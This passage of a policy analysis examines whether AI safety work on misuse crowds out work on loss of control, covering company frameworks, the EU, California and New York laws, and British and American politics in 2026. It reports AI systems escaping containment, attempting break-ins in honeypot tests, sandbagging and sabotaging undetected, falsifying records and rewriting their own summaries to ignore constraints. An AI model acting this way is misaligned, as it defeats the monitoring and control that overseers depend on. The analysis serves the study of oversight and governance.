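NIAID's reply was weakest on whether researchers were leaving other fields for biodefence. NIAID raised the question itself, but answered only that these researchers would still be adding to knowledge about infectious disease, and gave no count of how many had moved. Its figures for 2004 imply about 1,200 applications for biodefence grants and 3,600 for others, so biodefence made up about a quarter of applications. In 2000 it had accounted for fewer than 3% of NIAID's research grants. Some of that change was relabelling, but some established researchers probably moved too.

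Both sides could therefore have been right, because new funding can leave every existing budget intact and still draw away the people those budgets used to pay. The same could happen if a defence ministry paid AI engineers to test models for weapons risks. The comparison is imperfect because many microbiologists could switch, since most of their methods work on other bacteria. In AI, engineers who build tests for agents can move between topics in the same way, but virologists and alignment theorists can't.

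### What no dataset measures

No dataset measures how much loss-of-control research there would have been if less work had been done on misuse. Grant lists and staff totals record only what happened.

Counts of papers have this weakness too, and in them a quick benchmark counts as much as three years of theory. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, can track where their graduates work. That would show whether newcomers increasingly choose jobs in misuse research, but not what they would have done otherwise.

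Records of the choices funders and researchers made would be better evidence. The AI Safety Fund turned down around 90 proposals in its 2025 round, and their subjects and scores would show whether strong projects on loss of control narrowly lost to projects on misuse. Employers could ask new staff which other offers they turned down. Resolution will soon have dozens of new employees, and a list of their previous jobs would show how many came from misuse teams, other alignment groups or outside the field.

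## Do company rules and laws treat safety as mainly a matter of misuse?

A company's safety staff are likely to work on whatever its rules require before the next release. If the rules require tested filters for questions about weapons but only a written discussion of misalignment, more engineers will probably work on the filters. The leading companies' policies and the main laws now cover both misuse and misalignment, but they are usually more definite about misuse.

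### From a template to current thresholds

METR, the non-profit that helped develop the first company policies, also drafted the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* for developers behind the frontier to adapt. The draft has three capability thresholds. If a model reaches the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the company must have refusals or filters that malicious people cannot easily get around before it releases the model. If a model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks, the company must study whether it could cause a catastrophe and consider restrictions.

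Requirements on loss of control begin at the third threshold, automated AI research. Before using a model that can automate this research, even internally, the company must publish a plan for keeping alignment techniques in step with capabilities. It must also make a safety case that the model will not, for example, sabotage safety research. These requirements are demanding, but they would not apply to a misaligned model that could not yet automate research.

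The big companies' own policies have since gone beyond this template. The table uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons (High) | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |
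| OpenAI | Automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets (High) | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI | Giving every researcher the equivalent of a capable engineer as an assistant (High) | Stronger security |
| OpenAI | The Critical level in any of these three areas | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
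| Anthropic | Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Filters, access controls, red-teaming and security |
| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Similar protections over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | An account of capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk in regular reports |
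| Anthropic | Automated research | Ambitious security projects, monitoring of all important AI development, alignment assessments and outside review |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Security, and a review of the safety case before release |
| Google DeepMind | Automated AI research | The same, extended to large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning, then measures that researchers have still to develop |

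Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so half of its thresholds are about what AI systems might do on their own or how much they might speed up research. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks but none specifically for misalignment.

### When did misalignment get its own rules?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all considered more than misuse from the start. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a category called "model autonomy", and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, also had one for autonomy. But these categories were about what models could do, and the protections mostly assumed a human adversary. In October 2024, Anthropic said it was designing its deployment safeguards to prevent misuse, particularly for weapons (Anthropic, 2026).

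Google DeepMind added thresholds for deceptive models in February 2025, and OpenAI added safeguards against a misaligned model that April. Anthropic at first required a case about misalignment only for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said this was becoming harder to rule out and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

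Anthropic now has a separate threshold for misalignment, which depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to systems that staff rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with its successor's training. A moderately capable model could cross this threshold because a company gave it more responsibility, a change that a threshold based only on capability would not detect.

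The research threshold is more numerical. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI contributions plausibly double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company can at least try to measure this, although it would notice only after the acceleration had begun or once it was confident that one was coming.

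### A preference for what can be measured

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if evaluators can measure it and the harm it could cause is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 the company decided that self-replication did not yet qualify, and neither did long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. It moved both to a list of "research categories", along with sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards.

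This is one way misuse work could crowd out loss-of-control work without anyone intending it. Years of work on weapons and hacking produced tests that made both subjects measurable, so OpenAI set binding thresholds for them. Loss of control had fewer accepted tests, so OpenAI promised further research instead. OpenAI can fairly reply that a threshold nobody can test is of little use, and that it committed to developing better tests. But the list has no deadline, and a company under pressure to release a model will meet its binding requirements first.

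The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", though better than its predecessor, which had a single sentence on alignment. It also pointed out that only the hacking category triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger them, nor would one that reached the High level for speeding up AI research.

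OpenAI's approach to long-range autonomy is a partial exception. It says a "potential response" is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model at the High level in any category. The company has not said how autonomous a model must be for this to apply.

### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

The link between hacking and misalignment mattered in September 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. In tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and, on a hardened operating system, gone from an ordinary account to full control.

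If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for halting development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 version did not specify them, and OpenAI expected to do so before any model reached that level. In mid-August 2026 it was still planning the new version. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the existing framework dated from 2023. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, then decided that these "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model two days after the announcement.

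OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some organisations from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

OpenAI clearly acted because of the threshold, but the threshold did not determine when the company had done enough. OpenAI decided that itself while it had a model waiting for release.

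A threshold designed largely around attackers also led to work on misalignment. OpenAI said it had to guard against both malicious people using Astra and Astra taking unauthorised actions by itself. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check for unauthorised actions, it used a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which an agent stuck on a very hard task could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

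OpenAI also began monitoring customers' use of Astra for misaligned actions whenever the model uses tools. This is one of the clearest cases in any company's rules of work on misuse carrying over to loss of control. The monitoring depends on the model being good at hacking, though, so a misaligned model with other skills might not be monitored in the same way.

### Why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for this failure, which is one of propensity.

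The framework may still have played a part. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, it too needed adequate safeguards against misaligned action. OpenAI lists several ways a company could argue that such safeguards are adequate, including that the model consistently follows instructions. A model that keeps exceeding its scope undermines that argument. OpenAI could try to rely on monitoring or restricted permissions instead, but those would then have to catch or block more misaligned actions.

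The framework gives no figure for how often a model may exceed its scope. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it had a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Calling the decision "ad hoc" may therefore be unfair to the people who made it, since they may have applied an internal standard. But outsiders have not seen a pass mark and cannot tell whether the next model will be held to the same one.

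The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release because of misalignment alone. It is weaker evidence about the rules, because the published rules would probably have allowed the release if OpenAI's leaders had judged the other safeguards sufficient.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI's pauses also depended more on events and judgement than on a published threshold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Its reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be at the Critical level. Only the second came from the framework, and OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends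 beyond" that document.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training got round the barriers between it and the internet. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a statement OpenAI made in November. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

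Anthropic's policy was firmer in its first version, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if only the careful companies stop, the least careful ones will set the pace.

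The strongest requirement on misalignment is now only a recommendation. It calls for a convincing argument that AI systems will not commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet it but doesn't guarantee that it will. It does promise to delay development if it has a model that can automate research and is clearly ahead of its competitors, for as long as it believes it still has a significant lead. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that it will meet the full recommended standard on weapons, but there it commits to specific filters and security measures.

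### What the laws say about loss of control

GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws went further than the policies in some respects.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives loss of control the same status as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". For each of the four risks, companies that sign must describe how harm could happen, test the model, set measurable levels of risk and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. The levels must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. The code therefore lets companies decide what level of loss of control would be dangerous.

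California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
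- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Only the first is plainly about misuse. A cyberattack counts under the second only when the model acts without meaningful oversight, so an attack that a criminal closely directs would seem to fall outside it. Read literally, the law is more about AI systems acting on their own than about people using them. It also requires developers to address the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight.

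Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring or controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

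The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard this is to apply. It hurt nobody, so the entry on loss of control would not cover it. But agents tried to fool an automated scorer and falsified some of their records, in a test designed to measure hacking and not deception. OpenAI and a state official could reasonably disagree about whether that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law resembles California's but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, described one kind of incident more simply, as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". But the behaviour also had to be evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, which brings back much of the uncertainty.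 Without that condition, a company might have to report minor errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong file.

### Naming a danger and testing for it

OpenAI responded to the EU and California laws with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It uses the laws' lower threshold of about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The new document also has three levels for loss of control, which the older one lacks. OpenAI calls these levels "exploratory", except where they concern AI improving itself.

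The middle level for biology is easier to check than the one for loss of control. In biology, a model reaches the middle level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. "Meaningful" is vague, and the trial of 153 beginners was inconclusive, but evaluators would at least agree on what to measure.

For loss of control, the middle level requires a model to do long and complex tasks about as well as a human expert and to "reliably evade detection" by a variety of methods. OpenAI's results for Astra come close to this description but don't settle whether the model meets it. When the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being caught, and sometimes its sabotage also went undetected. It was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. The framework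 doesn't specify how often a model must evade detection to count as doing so "reliably", or which detection methods it must evade.

The highest level is also hard to identify, because it describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. If evaluators find no sign of evasion, the model may be safe or may have reached this level. The company would have to infer the level from other tests, such as asking the model to hide something the evaluators already know about.

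The consequences of reaching a level are also less clear for loss of control. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, whatever the danger. Its *Preparedness Framework* adds specific safeguards for biology and hacking, but not for most of loss of control.

Anthropic now mostly asks for an argument rather than a single test. The argument can rest on the model's limited capabilities at first, and later on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the model's propensities. This suits a danger that nobody can yet measure well, but it depends on how well people check the argument. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report covers a model above its automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, although the trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one at any time. Crossing the misalignment threshold doesn't trigger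 a review by itself.

OpenAI's honeypot test, in which Sol misbehaved 56% of the time, is closer to something a regulator could use. The temptation is defined and testers can count how often the model misbehaves, so a rule could set a maximum rate. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, so regulators would need several such tests and would have to keep changing them.

Disclosure rules are developing along similar lines. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a procedure OpenAI introduced in September for reporting cases of misalignment before it has finished investigating them. The first batch included a model that had altered the summaries it used to continue its own work so as to disregard its constraints. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company found 27 instances of this. Any employee can flag a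 case, but senior safety staff decide what happens next. OpenAI says it plans to develop more objective criteria with other companies and regulators.

### Has "safety" become a narrower word?

People who make this complaint often mean different things. Some regret that governments dropped bias and fairness when they renamed their testing institutes. Others think companies now take fewer dangers seriously. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear weapons and self-replication to the research list. But Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided, and some praised the clearer categories and the stronger emphasis on replication and on models that evade safeguards.

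The same revision dropped some dangers and gave misalignment more attention. Taken together, the policies and laws give loss of control a larger place than they did in 2023, so they don't support the claim that official definitions of safety have shrunk to misuse. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the spec's foundation is now faithfulness to what people intend, with minimising harm as a separate value. OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully follow the spec.

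The complaint that safety is treated as mainly a matter of misuse is more convincing about practice. Engineers have fairly clear criteria for what a model must do to pass on weapons questions, but much less clear criteria for sabotage. Over time, they can come to see the work with clear criteria as all of safety work.

Researchers who worry about extinction complain instead that "safety" became too broad. Companies used the word, and later "alignment", for keeping chatbots polite as well as for preventing catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised a deliberately clumsy substitute, "AI notkilleveryoneism", which companies were unlikely to use in their marketing. Some bloggers adopted it half-jokingly, but it is unlikely to appear in a law.

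The new word wouldn't settle the dispute over misuse, because it classifies dangers by severity rather than by who causes them. It could cover an engineered pandemic that a terrorist started with a model's help, but it would not cover an AI agent that broke into one company and stopped there.

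## Does political support won on misuse extend to loss of control?

Safety laws and institutes need politicians behind them, and most politicians can picture a hacker or a terrorist more easily than an AI system that nobody can stop. Supporters of carry-over hope that concern about misuse will lead governments on to the less familiar danger. Their argument has three steps:

1. Officials accept a familiar threat, such as criminals using AI to attack hospitals.
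2. They create institutions and hire experts to deal with it.
3. When the same experts warn about loss of control, officials listen because they already trust them.

Officials must then adopt measures that suit loss of control, which may not be the ones they chose against misuse.

### From concern to institutions

British and American officials both accept that misuse is dangerous. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. The American testing centre's instructions of June 2025 listed hacking and weapons first.

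Political support doesn't reliably bring funding, however. In May 2024, 25 prominent AI experts pointed out that the American institute had $10 million a year while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). Two and a half years later, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* still put the centre's allocation at about $10 million.

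Two computer scientists known for doubting forecasts of AI catastrophe see the same neglect of pandemics, a much more familiar risk. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

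Britain built a well-funded institution, but misuse was only part of the reason. The Star traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. AISI's first plan also included loss of control, so Britain is not a clean test of the argument.

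MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, is a cleaner example because it usually deals with terrorists and spies. Its director-general has warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records that a peer quoted this in the House of Lords in January 2026, alongside a similar warning from AISI. The minister had just told the House that the government would "remain vigilant" and that AISI's findings would inform existing regulators. In March, Narayan said only that many experts took the possibility of loss of control seriously. Security experts had warned of loss of control, but ministers still showed little sign of changing policy.

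### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. By his own account, he at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. When Burnham then faced questions in the House of Commons, he acknowledged "risks to national security", as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports. At that point he was still answering a warning about extinction in terms usually used for threats such as espionage and hacking.

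On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AISI had written to him about loss of control. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and AISI thought this had brought recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, much closer in recent months. It also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

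Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign it as a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, at the end of Britain's year in the chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
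- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A security institute raised loss of control, and within months a prime minister with little background in AI had made the subject his main priority for the G20. This is the strongest evidence for the legitimacy argument.

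He had other reasons to act, though. Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. AISI's argument about self-improvement also drew on what companies were doing with their models, which is quite different from tests of hacking or weapons. A cyberattack had just forced some services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

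Burnham conflated the two dangers. Three days after the committee hearing, he said that the recent surge in cyberattacks underlined the need for action, then added that "humans need to remain in control", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Investigators had not yet identified the attackers when he spoke to the committee. If they were criminals using AI tools, humans were in control of the attack. Concern about misuse can evidently help a politician argue for human control even when the example doesn't support the argument, but support won this way may lead to the wrong remedy.

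Burnham's firmest commitments mostly concern cyberattacks. The Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, with no breakdown between them. A cybersecurity bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. On loss of control, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee, and AISI will publish proposed international standards for other governments to discuss.

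Earlier, in September, 22 countries adopted a declaration on human control of frontier AI that Finland and Norway had put forward at the United Nations. Britain and the United States did not join, according to mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026), an Armenian news report. A person familiar with the British government's thinking said it feared that signing formal agreements would alienate the White House. Politico's sources said in December that few people knew what form Burnham's compact would take.

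### The United States accepts the threat and rejects the limits

Experts who have earned officials' trust can end up studying a foreign rival instead of loss of control. In May 2025 the two leaders of the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China praised the "unique technical expertise" of America's AI testing institute. They asked it to assess Chinese models, compare them with American ones and help companies prevent the theft of their technology, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute to Counter China's Growing AI Threat*.

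The Trump administration has consistently opposed international limits on AI. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

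In September every G20 member, including Britain, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a set of non-binding American guidelines. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles ask governments to regulate sector by sector and avoid creating new bodies to govern AI. Burnham will ask the same countries to agree to his compact. At the G20 meeting, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. Under that rule a government could act on cyberattacks, which happen every day, but could not act to prevent loss of control until a serious case had occurred.

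Later that month Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

The accord that Trump signed with six technology companies at the end of September complicates this picture. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also announce a timetable for controls that monitor the alignment of their models, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This monitoring will concentrate on "critical areas, including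 cybersecurity and biosecurity", according to the White House's full sentence, printed in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

An administration that dismisses talk of an AI takeover has asked companies to check for misaligned behaviour. It seems to have done so because of cybersecurity concerns, since a model that enters someone else's network without permission looks like an intruder. A model that quietly distorted its developer's safety research would be harder to treat as a cybersecurity problem. The accord extends concern about misuse to misaligned behaviour, but it is voluntary, so companies could later drop any limits they accept under it.

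The American record is an imperfect test of whether officials listen to experts they trust. The testing centre had little chance to warn anyone in public because it had a small budget, changed directors and halted publication. The legitimacy argument may have failed there because a strong institution was never built.

### Which warning got through?

The legitimacy argument assumes that people respond more readily to familiar threats. Events in September 2026 cast some doubt on this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning about extinction, and the story spread far beyond the technology press. The two computer scientists noticed that the summer's hacks by AI agents had produced only a few headlines, and judged that the hacks had received orders of magnitude less attention than the resignation.

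They explain the difference partly by distinguishing whether people worry about AI from how much it is on their minds. Many people tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but in Gallup's polls only about half a percent name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is a more visceral idea. Safety advocates were also eager to promote the story, and the public learned that some executives building these systems thought catastrophe quite likely.

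If they are right, an extreme warning about loss of control can reach the public without warnings about misuse coming first, and years of hacking tests may have been unnecessary for that purpose. But the comparison is imperfect, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The public was ignoring a small, real case of AI systems exceeding their instructions while responding to a prediction of a much larger one. The severity of the claim may have mattered more than whether a person or a machine was to blame.

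Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reads the same events differently in his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that people were not receptive to earlier warnings, but that the Hugging Face attack and a striking AI result in mathematics had changed this by September, so a fairly ordinary resignation set off a large reaction. *AI 185 preference cascade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise describes opinion as already shifting before Coxon resigned. On this account the hacks did matter, but a count of headlines would miss their effect. Polls taken before July, in August and after the resignation could help show which explanation is right.

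The people who would have to write any rules knew about the Hugging Face attack, even if few voters did. After the attack, the chair of the House of Commons technology committee sent a letter asking ministers what they had discussed with AI companies about stopping models from bypassing containment, according to the UK Parliament's copy.

A burst of interest may not last, either. In a preprint from November 2025, before Coxon resigned, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued that campaigns about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. This favours starting with everyday harms like these. But governments have built their testing programmes around weapons and cyberattacks, so the finding gives little support to starting with misuse in particular.

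### Does one fear distract from another?

Critics of existential-risk research have long complained that it diverts attention from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

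One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

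The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
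| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in the third experiment also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely, whichever headlines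 they had read.

The experiments tested whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, whereas critics of misuse work fear the reverse, that a nearer danger reduces concern about loss of control. Another researcher could estimate this reverse effect, because one group read only about immediate harms and Hoes and Gilardi have published their data. The estimate would still be indirect, because the immediate harms they studied were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and did not include engineered viruses or attacks on power grids.

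A larger gap lies between what people feel and what institutions do. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a minister with room for one AI bill, or an institute with ten days of access to a new model, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation still open. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to support the broader claim that concern about one AI risk usually adds to concern about others. This is plausible as a description of public opinion, but any crowding out would happen mainly in budgets and mandates, which the experiments did not study.

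### When the remedies conflict

A government that worries equally about misuse and loss of control may still find that they call for different policies. To prevent misuse by criminals or hostile states, it will want to restrict who can use powerful models and keep its own companies ahead, so that defenders have better tools than attackers. But staying ahead doesn't protect against loss of control, because the leading company may be the first to lose control of its system. If that company slows down alone, a rival may build the same system a few months later, so the remedy may be to slow everyone, including rivals.

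Washington has been more willing to restrict access than to slow development. It briefly imposed export controls that blocked foreign access to one of Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that the G7 meeting of leading economies in June 2026 included calls for a trusted-access scheme. Truthdig's opinion piece *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American technological primacy as a matter of national security, it can call any slowdown dangerous. Misuse work may then strengthen opponents of a slowdown, who can cite every new hacking capability as a reason to reach the next one before China does.

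The two remedies can be combined. Amodei has called for both slower development and tighter controls on chip sales to China. A company or country with a secure lead can pause without being overtaken. On the day of Burnham's speech, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer.

But a general slowdown would need China's agreement, and restrictions aimed at China could make that agreement harder to get. In September a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its strongest models from China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has highlighted a related problem from an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which is that countries that hold back may be unable to stop a rival's dangerous project.

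A precaution against misuse can also weaken checks on misalignment. The White House told OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. That concern is reasonable for a model that can hack, but the instruction would also have delayed testing by one of the few outside bodies able to study how the model behaves when nobody is directing it.

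Some policies avoid the conflict. In August 2026, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* cited the thousands of previously unknown software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found as a reason for binding rules on developers of the most powerful models. Such rules could cover misalignment as well as misuse. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning AISI into a regulator with enforcement powers, which would build on an institution that already tests for both. Evidence of misuse gives much less support to the ban demanded in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, since a government can reduce most hacking without banning anything. None of Burnham's four guardrails requires a company to slow down, which may make them easier to agree on but less useful if AISI's fear proves correct.

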